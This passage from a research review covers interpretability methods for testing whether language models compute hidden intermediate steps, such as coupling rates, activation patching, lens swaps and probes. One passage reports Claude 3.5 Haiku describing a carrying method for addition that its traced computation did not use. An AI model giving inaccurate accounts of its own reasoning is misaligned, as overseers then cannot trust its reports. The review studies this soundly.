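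Filler doesn't always help by giving the model room to work on the question, though. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the benefit depended on the kind, the task, the model and the number of solved examples in the prompt. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most without examples helped most with five or ten. In one multiplication test without examples, they blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model could not have used those tokens to work on the question, yet the improvement remained. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the answer to a different position.

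Without a control like this one, an improvement from filler is therefore poor evidence of hidden steps. Even when the filler holds intermediate values, the improvement alone doesn't show that the model had to compute one value before another.

### Comparisons with human response times

Some researchers test whether problems that take people longer are also harder for a model. Greenblatt used this comparison to detect memorised answers. On several older sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 percent right without written reasoning, and its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. Taking this as strong evidence that the model had seen the answers before, Greenblatt built a new set of problems. Psychologists make much the same inference when adults answer sums of different sizes equally quickly.

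On the new problems, success did depend on difficulty. When each problem was shown five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those estimated to take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. The estimates came from Opus 4.5 itself, not from timing competitors, so they may partly reflect which problems are hard for the model.

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tracked how strongly a model favoured competing answers from layer to layer. These changes helped to predict measurements from people, including response times, beyond what the model's final output could predict. Layers can therefore carry some information about difficulty that the answer alone does not, which is a reason to take layer order seriously as a measure of timing.

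A match of this kind doesn't show which steps the model took. People presumably take longer to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 than 4 + 17, and a model may need more layers for it, whether the model first adds 4 and 17 to get 21 or doubles each separately. Large or unfamiliar numbers could also slow people and models for different reasons. In the dispute over small additions, response times did not settle which process people were using, even though the times came from the people being studied.

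## Errors: do wrong answers follow from wrong intermediate steps?

If a model works out the first sum in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and then uses it, a mistake in the sum should carry through to the answer. If the decoded sum is 22 instead of 21, the model should answer 22 × 2 + 7 = 51. A correct answer can't show which method the model used, because every sound method gives 49. Wrong answers differ between methods, which is why an answer of 28 to 8 × 4, one four too few, suggested that a child had at some point added fours.

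Some wrong answers can't come from an error in the sum alone. If the sum is off by a whole number, the answer is off by an even number. An answer of 50 is off by an odd number, so the model must have made an error in another step.

### The coupling rate

To test the prediction, a researcher can run the model on many problems and keep the runs in which the decoder returned a wrong intermediate value. The coupling rate is the share of those runs in which the model gave the wrong answer that the decoded value predicts. Six such runs might look like this:

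| Problem (illustrative) | Correct sum | Decoded sum | Predicted answer | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 | 22 | 51 | 51 | Yes |
| (8 + 15) × 2 + 6 | 23 | 22 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| (9 + 16) × 2 + 3 | 25 | 35 | 73 | 73 | Yes |
| (6 + 12) × 2 + 5 | 18 | 19 | 43 | 41 | No |
| (7 + 19) × 2 + 4 | 26 | 25 | 54 | 57 | No |
| (3 + 28) × 2 + 9 | 31 | 32 | 73 | 73 | Yes |

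Four of the six answers match, so the coupling rate is 67 percent. Some of the matches could be luck, since decoders and models may both tend to miss by small amounts. To estimate how many, the researcher randomly reassigns the decoder's errors in the table (+1, −1, +10, +1, −1 and +1) among the six problems and works out the predicted answers again. Across all possible shuffles, an average of 1.5 of the six answers match, or 25 percent. She shuffles the errors rather than the decoded sums because a sum from a different problem would usually be far off and match almost nothing, which would make the baseline too easy to beat. A real test would need far more than six runs.

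A low coupling rate is hard to interpret because the decoder also makes mistakes. Suppose that over 1,000 problems a model always uses the sum it computes but gets that sum wrong 20 times, and the decoder misreads 40 of the correct sums. The decoder then returns 60 wrong sums, and the model's answer matches the one predicted from the wrong sum in only 20 of those cases. The coupling rate is 33 percent, even though the model used its sum every time. The fourth row of the table could be an example. The model answered correctly, so either the decoder misread 18 as 19 or the model held 19 and didn't use it.

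A high rate can also occur when the model never computes the decoded step. If the model misreads 17 as 18 in 2 × (4 + 17) + 7, a probe that adds up copies of the inputs will return 22. A model that doubles 4 and 18 separately will still answer 8 + 36 + 7 = 51. The readout and the answer then agree because they share a misread input, even though the model never computed 22.

### When the answer gives away the step

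A reversible second step creates a more serious confound. Suppose the model answers 51 for some unrelated reason, and the decoder reads the state after that answer has formed. The decoder can then undo the second step by subtracting 7 and halving, which gives 22. The coupling rate would be perfect, but only because the decoder derived the wrong intermediate value from the wrong answer. More data doesn't help when each answer corresponds to exactly one intermediate value, as Merin found with the looped model, where a + b was also the model's answer plus c.

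The remedy is a second step that is many-to-one, so that several intermediate values lead to the same answer. For example, a prompt could assign one of four colours at random to every sum from 1 to 40, ten sums to each colour, and then ask for the colour of 4 + 17. Say that 21 is red and 22 is blue. The test then has two parts:

1. On runs where the model correctly answers "red", check how often the decoder returns 21 and not one of the other nine red sums. If all the sums are equally common, a decoder that has only the answer to go on will be right about one time in ten.
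2. If the decoder does much better than that, look at the runs where it returns a wrong sum. When it returns 22, the model should answer "blue".

The second part means little without the first, because a decoder that works backwards from the answer "blue" will always return a sum that maps to blue, so its sums will appear perfectly coupled to the answers.

The random colours also make it hard for the model to skip the sum. Asking for the last digit of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 would be many-to-one as well, but a model could answer by tracking last digits without computing 21. For the city question, a researcher could ask for the continent instead of the capital. "Europe" doesn't identify France, though the model may have a stored link from Lyon to Europe.

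With only four possible answers in this design, roughly a quarter of the predictions will be correct by chance, so the test needs more runs. The design also doesn't stop a decoder from combining the answer with copies of 4 and 17. Ruling that out requires a separate control.

### Groups of questions instead of single runs

Very few published studies seem to compare errors in the decoded steps with errors in the answers, run by run. This comparison is routine for written reasoning, since anyone can read the steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), for instance, sorts models' written answers by whether each step was right, whether any was missing and whether the final answer was right. Its categories include correct steps that lead to a wrong conclusion and correct answers that skip a required step. The same sorting would work for decoded steps if the decoder were accurate enough.

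*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may be the study of hidden steps that comes closest to addressing this question. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions that chain two to four facts, and separated the questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong despite knowing every fact. On the wrong ones, entities from later in the chain were harder to decode, especially in the early layers. Even in the late layers, the correct answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities. DeepSeek V3's failures at adding two remembered facts followed a similar pattern.

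These results suggest that many errors arise after the first step. They compare whole groups of questions, so although the right entity was harder to find when the model answered wrongly, they don't show that a model representing the wrong country then named that country's capital.

Liu and colleagues also doubt that the steps always run in sequence. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, they could decode the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity at the subject token only from layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls many related entities at once and selects among them in later layers. If so, a wrong answer could come from a bad selection even when the bridge entity was correct, which would make the coupling rate low. However, they did not find this reversed order on two-hop questions. Patchscopes output from such early layers can also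 be noisy, although they checked the result with two kinds of filter.

### Accuracy on one fact and on two

Accuracy alone can also provide some evidence, without any decoder. If a model knows the first fact with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and always chains them, its accuracy on the two-hop question should be about

p₁ × p₂

This assumes the two kinds of failure are independent. A much lower score means the model often recalls both facts but fails to combine them. A higher score suggests a shortcut, particularly if the model answers the two-hop question correctly but gets one of the single facts wrong.

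Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they tested whether a prompt that describes Stevie Wonder indirectly makes the model recall him more strongly than a prompt that describes someone else. For the second, they tested whether strengthening that recall helps the model use its stored information about him. For some types of fact, they found both hops in more than 80 percent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop, which is the one a decoder detects when it finds "Stevie Wonder". Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

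With facts about celebrities, it's hard to rule out that the model has seen the answer before. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by using invented facts. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts appeared in separate documents. The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in a written chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

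Second hops starting too late explain only part of the failure. If facts were stored in random layers, the first would come before the second about half the time, so a model with no other problem should answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, but it still performed close to chance. Training the model to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer didn't help either, because what it learned didn't extend to new questions.

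The results changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Over 17 such sets of facts, the model correctly answered more than 99 percent of questions about the invented fact and about 65 percent of those about the real one. If it always combined the facts it knew, it would answer about 64 percent (0.99 × 0.65) of the questions that needed both. It answered roughly 20 percent, well above chance. It couldn't have memorised a link between an invented person and the creator of Scala, so this is strong evidence that it sometimes took both steps. The gap between 20 and 64 percent also shows that it often failed to combine facts it knew. Balesni and colleagues warn that experiments on this subject can mislead in both directions, since models can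 use shortcuts with familiar facts and may handle invented facts differently from those learned in pretraining.

Later models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). Few documents are likely to connect those two facts, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop ones with filler tokens, and 46 and 18 percent without. (There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in text that the interface didn't return.) On four-hop questions, all the models were at or near chance.

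Models don't easily learn to combine two facts through an intermediate step, though. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch, the largest with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. The test gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Even the largest models did not reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B is about the same size and did use the country in the city question, so size alone can't explain the difference. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), baseline models correctly answered 97 percent of single-fact questions about a held-out group of people. Yet they rarely gave the correct birthday for a person's friend, even when they could answer separate questions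 about who the friend was and when the friend was born.

Wrong answers in two-hop tests can also be ambiguous. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises alongside the relevant ones. Such a guess may be the end of a different chain, which is also the answer a model would give if it had followed the wrong bridge entity. The coupling rate could distinguish the two cases, because the decoder should return the wrong entity more often when the model followed it than when the model guessed.

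Even a model that takes both steps may have a modest coupling rate, because it can use two routes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing Texas with California in that route changed the answer to Sacramento. But a more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time. If the model had got the state wrong on its own, the direct route might still have produced the right answer.

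### Other routes through arithmetic

Arithmetic has shortcuts of its own, and they can be exposed by problems on which they fail. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained small GPT-2 models on chains of additions and subtractions, such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b

A model can find c by working out a, then b, then c. It can also add and subtract the numbers in order, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, and get the same answer, 9. This shortcut fails when the variable comes after the minus sign. In a = 1 + 2, b = 9 − a, c = 4 + b, the correct answer is 10, but a model that still subtracts the 9 gets 1 + 2 − 9 + 4 = −2.

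When the training problems always listed the steps in order, the model learned to solve them step by step. It reached 99 percent accuracy on problems one step longer than any in its training, and subtracted variables made little difference. When the order varied in training, the model did badly on exactly the problems where the shortcut fails, which are those with subtracted variables. On five-step problems listed in order, its accuracy was 92 percent with no subtracted variables, 20 percent with one and 4 percent with two.

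Larger models showed the same weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two of the variables came after a minus sign. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. This is good evidence that 2024 models did not calculate strictly step by step, though newer ones may differ. It isn't conclusive, because even a model that does take the steps may have trouble tracking which variable to subtract from what. The model trained on ordered problems didn't have to track this, since each variable always came from the step before.

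A single addition or subtraction may not follow a textbook method either. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four open models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each raise the scores of certain answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but together they usually give it the highest score. Only about 200 neurons per layer mattered for each operation, and the researchers matched 91 percent of these to a recognisable rule.

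To test this account, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer. Slightly more rules applied to the problems Llama 3 got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer a little less support. Mistakes of this kind should often satisfy most of the rules. For 226 − 68, a model might answer 168, which, like the correct answer 158, is even, ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180.

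According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by yet another method. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while a second computes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to the estimate. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

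That is the school method, and nothing in the traced calculation corresponds to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. Nisbett and Wilson raised a similar concern about people's reports. But the tracing also has weaknesses. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that the graphs come from a replacement model trained to approximate parts of the original. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

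Each route predicts different mistakes on 36 + 59:

| Route | What goes wrong | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding columns and carrying | The model forgets the carried 1 | 85 |
| Two parallel paths | The estimate is too low or too high | 85 or 105 |
| Two parallel paths | The last digit is wrong | 94 or 96 |
| Bag of heuristics | The rules favour 95 too weakly | A number that satisfies most of the rules, such as 93 |

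An answer of 85 fits both of the first two rows, so one mistake wouldn't show whether Claude's description was right, but a pattern of mistakes could. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low, and it can happen only when there is something to carry. A bad estimate can make the answer too high or too low, even for a sum like 32 + 54, where nothing needs carrying.

A model that uses these routes can still compute intermediate steps in longer problems. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, the graph showed 9 as an intermediate value, however the model had computed it. The features for 4 + 5 also pushed the model towards answering 9 immediately, but other features, which were active when a calculation was unfinished, counteracted this. This suggests that a model can also make a mistake by stopping too early, which is probably what happened if it answers 21 to (4 + 17)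 × 2 + 7.

Good models make few mistakes on easy sums, so researchers have few errors to study, as Groen did with his first graders, but they can create errors instead. Lindsey and colleagues used a journal citation in which the model had to predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. They replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9. The prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

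## Changing a decoded step to see whether the answer follows

An intervention lets the researcher choose the wrong value, the layer and the token position, rather than rely on whatever errors the model happens to make. If a model working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 uses the sum 21, changing that value to 30 inside the model should make it answer 67.

### One replacement, step by step

The standard method is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the state of one part of the model. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that part's state with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

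Replacing a whole state moves everything in it. To move a single value, the researcher replaces only the component along one direction v, a vector of length one:

h(patched) = h + (v · h(donor) − v · h) v

Here h is the state in the run she is changing, and h(donor) is the state she saved from the other run. For the arithmetic problem, she would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a donor problem with a different first sum, such as (18 + 12) × 5 + 1, and save the state at one layer and token position.
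2. Run it on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 as far as the same place.
3. Replace the component that seems to hold the sum with the donor's.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and read the answer.

The donor also has a different multiplier and a different last number, so the possible answers point to different explanations:

| Answer (illustrative) | Calculation | What the edit probably did |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 21 × 2 + 7 | Nothing that affected the answer |
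| 67 | 30 × 2 + 7 | Replaced the sum |
| 106 | 21 × 5 + 1 | Replaced the later operations |
| 151 | 30 × 5 + 1 | Carried over the donor's finished answer |
| 58 | None | Damaged the state |

The problem (13 + 17) × 2 + 7 would be a bad donor. Its first sum is also 30, but its own answer is 67, so an edit that merely carried over the finished answer would look like a success. Even with a good donor, the model could compute 67 from copies of 18 and 12 that moved along with the component, and ruling that out takes a separate control.

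### Why a damaged answer is weaker evidence

Suppose the researcher erases the component for 21 and the model answers 58. The model may have needed the sum, but almost any large disturbance would produce a wrong number. Very few would produce 67 by chance.

Lindsey and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals. The model evidently needed those features, but this result doesn't show whether it used Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. It is hard to see how it would do so unless later layers looked up the capital of whichever state the features represented.

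An edit is more informative when it harms only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on maths word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. General damage would not obviously produce this pattern, although it might if hard tasks are more fragile than easy ones. Because the edit removes ten directions at once, it can't identify the value that a particular question needed.

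### Swaps with the Jacobian lens

The swaps that Gurnee and colleagues made with the Jacobian lens need no donor run. The lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how much of each direction the state contained and exchanged the two amounts:

h(patched) = h + (c(ant) − c(spider)) × (v(spider) − v(ant))

The vectors v are the lens directions for the two words, and the numbers c are how much of each the state contains. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the state perpendicular to both directions stays the same. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

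They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap counted as a success only if the answer it implied ranked first. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping a planned word can also change the words the model writes before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens output before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced this decoded "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

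In another experiment, they made the same swap for several questions. Replacing the model's direction for France with the one for China made it give China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked. A direction that only pushed the model towards "Beijing" could not have produced the correct language and continent. The prompts named France, so the experiment tests how later layers use a concept, not whether the model inferred it.

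Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, but none of 48 worked for numbers. Failures were most common where the lens direction had been only weakly active before the edit. The model may handle small numbers outside the space that the lens covers, or the lens directions for number words may not match the model's own well. Either way, a failed lens swap on 21 would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the sum. The edit built from average states did change Opus 4.5's arithmetic answer.

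Some of the failures presumably come from the lens, so the 70 percent also can't be read as the share of questions the model solved in two steps.

### Which part of a representation has the effect

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's state over prompts that implied China through various clues, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split each vector into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately:

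| What they swapped | Swaps that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part inside the lens space | 61% |
| The part outside the lens space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row tests whether the 28 percent arose because later layers used the outside part to form the new concept again inside the lens space. To block this, the researchers held the original concept's lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, and the effect nearly vanished. They conclude that the outside part acts mainly through the lens space. That is probably right, but holding the coordinates fixed also reinstates the original concept at every layer, which could overpower an independent effect of the outside part.

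These results matter for anyone who relies on a probe, because a probe can draw on the whole state. It may accurately decode "China" from the large part of the representation that has little effect on the answer.

### An outside assessment

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the two-hop swaps compelling but considers two simpler explanations. One is the "Frenchness" shortcut, in which France is never a step on the way to Paris. The other is that the directions for France and Paris may be close together, so that replacing France partly replaces Paris and no second step is necessary. In Sonnet, swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, which counts against both explanations.

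The reviewer was also impressed by a task in which the model was told that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and was then asked to choose A or B. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping these between the happy and sad versions reversed the model's choice in both cases. Similarity does not obviously explain this result, because there is no clear reason why the direction for "switch" should resemble the one for "B".

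The reviewer and two collaborators built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages instead of 1,000, and report that the core claims held. Swapping an intermediate word worked in the multilingual task, and swapping an item the model had chosen to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, and the two-hop swaps gave weaker evidence of a separate step than they did in Sonnet. So the replication supports the lens as a tool more than it supports the claim that this smaller model takes hidden steps in sequence.

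The reviewer's remaining doubts are about noise. A lens direction only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, and the error matters more for editing the concept than for reading it. Removing the lens direction leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error. Edits are even less reliable when the model writes a long text afterwards, because they may only change how likely the model is to write a certain word, which then influences the rest of the text.

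In an experiment reported in the review itself, Qwen's lens displayed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. When the team subtracted the directions for these tokens, the model recognised fewer puns. For example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with praise for the nutritional value of eggs. The team counted only coherent, relevant replies, but the reviewer concedes that it is always hard to rule out that such an edit just breaks the model.

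### Edits that create the effect they seem to find

An edit can produce exactly the predicted answer without changing the value the model uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units that returns its input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but the output would include twice its value if it were active. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output.

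Suppose the input is 21 and the donor's input is 30. The researcher patches along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output (2 × unit 2 + unit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Donor run | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| After the patch | 25.5 | 4.5 | 21 | 30 |

The output changes to 30, as if the patch had replaced the stored value, but unit 3 still holds 21. The difference between the two runs comes from unit 1, which can't affect the output. The patch spreads that difference over units 1 and 2, which activates unit 2, a normally dormant direction. It also puts the network into a state that no input could produce.

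Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in such a small network these roles depend on the choice of axes, so they looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found no significant contribution from the neurons in one layer. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would change the answer, and still found one among those neurons.

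Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47 percent on average. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect anything later in the model, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. If the remaining part carried the information, removing the disconnected part should have made little difference. Patching all the neurons in the layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

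The same checks gave a different result in the residual stream. There, the patch made the model prefer the wrong name on average, though less strongly than it had preferred the right one. The preference still reversed when the patch left out the part that the relevant later components don't read, and when it replaced the entire state. Every update at a token position passes through the residual stream, so information can't bypass an edit there by another path at the same position.

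This illusion is less likely with the Jacobian-lens swaps because they edit the residual stream and because the researchers did not search for directions that gave the desired answers on the test prompts. However, swaps at double strength push the state further from anything the model would normally produce, so the extra successes at that strength are weaker evidence.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

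Some researchers train a reversible mapping from the model's state to new coordinates, so that one group of coordinates behaves like the intermediate value. They swap that group between two runs, convert the result back, and measure how often the model gives the answer their proposed algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that passing this test doesn't show that a network uses a given algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable mapping exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that produces it. A complex mapping can then compute what the answer should be from the input and set the layer to a state that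 produces that answer, much as a complex probe can do an addition itself instead of reading the result from the network.

The proof shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings on the same kind of name-completion task and tested them on held-out examples. In language models with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task, the edits gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time.

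They also followed a model with 410 million parameters through training. A complex mapping was close to perfect from the start, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A linear mapping, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. An untrained copy is therefore a useful control, because if the same procedure succeeds there, its success in the trained model is not evidence of a hidden step.

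Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but misses information that models encode non-linearly, and there is good evidence that they encode some information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping can be. The lens swaps avoid most of this difficulty because they are linear and use directions fixed beforehand.

### When the model works around the edit

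A model can also give its original answer after an edit to a value that it normally uses. One reason is that it can reach the same answer another way. For example, the direct link from Dallas to Austin could hide the effect of a weaker edit to Texas. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which disabling one component of a model caused others to take over its function.

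Kang and colleagues at Brown University found that an edit can change which information a model relies on. They edited written steps, not hidden ones, as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B worked through 256 additions of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the working included "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model would continue with 641. At this step, it followed the altered number only 21.1 percent of the time, which suggests it mostly did not rely on its written working.

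They then controlled the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one:

| Attention pattern | Answers that followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from runs with altered numbers | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from runs without altered numbers | 73.3% |

Fixing the pattern did not by itself make the model follow the altered number, as the middle row shows. The model followed it mostly when it had to read its working as it does when the number is unaltered. It probably detects the mismatch and draws on other tokens instead. Consistent with this, changing the number's internal representation usually worked in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier layers, when the model could still adjust, or in later ones, when the answer was presumably settled.

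This resembles reactivity in people. The closest parallel would be slipping a wrong subtotal into a child's working. If she notices and starts again, her correct answer doesn't show that she would have ignored the right subtotal. Russo and colleagues used silent work as a baseline, but an unmodified run is a less useful one because the model writes 541 whether it reads the 511 or works out the sum some other way. Researchers can, however, hold a model's attention fixed, which they can't do with a child.

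The 73.3 percent doesn't directly measure how often the model uses its working in ordinary runs, because fixing the attention is a further intervention. The experiment also doesn't establish that models react this way to edited hidden values, though they might. After an edit from 21 to 30, the prompt still contains 4 and 17, and later layers may be able to add them again.

### What a success and a failure each justify

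Suppose researchers choose the component and the size of the edit in advance, the edit passes the checks for dormant directions and overly flexible mappings, and the model gives the one answer that the new value predicts. They can then conclude that the later layers treat this component as the value, and that it can determine the answer at that place and on that kind of prompt. In the report's terms, the value is probably used. This result doesn't show how the model formed the value or rule out a second route that would have given the same answer.

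A failed edit shows only that this edit, at this place and strength, did not change the answer. The direction may have been wrong, the edit may have been too weak or too late, or a backup route may have compensated. Gurnee and colleagues tried to change where a model broke its lines by replacing line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties. The line breaks did not change, but the lens had displayed no numbers during that task, so there was hardly anything to replace.

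An edit's failure to change the answer is stronger evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the decoded step if the same edit works on another task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named, so the edit was strong enough to have an effect, but it didn't change the language in which the model continued the passage.

The choice of task can also hide a value's role. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either the country described or a different country. Removing the lens direction for "France" from the earlier layers in which the lens gives meaningful output had almost no effect when the model had to name the country described. When the model had to name a different one, the same kind of edit made failures about five times as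 common across 63 items. A researcher who tested only the first question would have concluded that the model did not use the concept in those layers.

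## Telling a computed value from copies and mixtures of the inputs

If a model holds copies of 4 and 17, a probe can appear to read out 21, and an edit of 21 can appear to work, even though the model never computed the sum. Merin designed a set of tests to catch both errors and checked each test on cases with a known answer. Merin began this work because an earlier probe had failed when it should have succeeded.

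### A digit that is present but hard to read

Merin originally aimed to find intermediate values at the last token of a word problem, just before the model answers. As a check, Merin first tested whether a probe could read something much simpler at that token, the last digit of the largest number in the question. The probe was right 40.8 percent of the time, the same as always guessing the most common digit. Probes read a copied digit perfectly at the digit's own token, but no better than chance from three tokens later.

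Merin used minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, to show that the last token's state still contained the digit. Each of 137 families had ten copies of one question, identical except for the last digit of one number, which ran from 0 to 9. Any difference between the ten states at the last token must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the family's average state from each of the ten and trained a probe on the resulting vectors.

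For example, one number inside the model might be 500 plus the digit for a question about stickers, and 503 plus the digit for a question about buses. A reading of 507 could then mean a 7 in the stickers question or a 4 in the buses question. Comparing all ten versions of a question lets the subtraction remove the 500 or 503, leaving only the digit.

The two kinds of probe gave very different results (chance is 0.10):

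| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best probe on single prompts, with thousands of training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 |

The last column comes from 5,249 training questions for the two smallest models and 45,249 for the others. The 0.52 is for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer tested in that model scored above 0.29. More questions might help a little, since the final doubling of the data added one to two percentage points on test questions that resembled the added ones. The minimal-pair probe needs several versions of the same question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't decode a new prompt.

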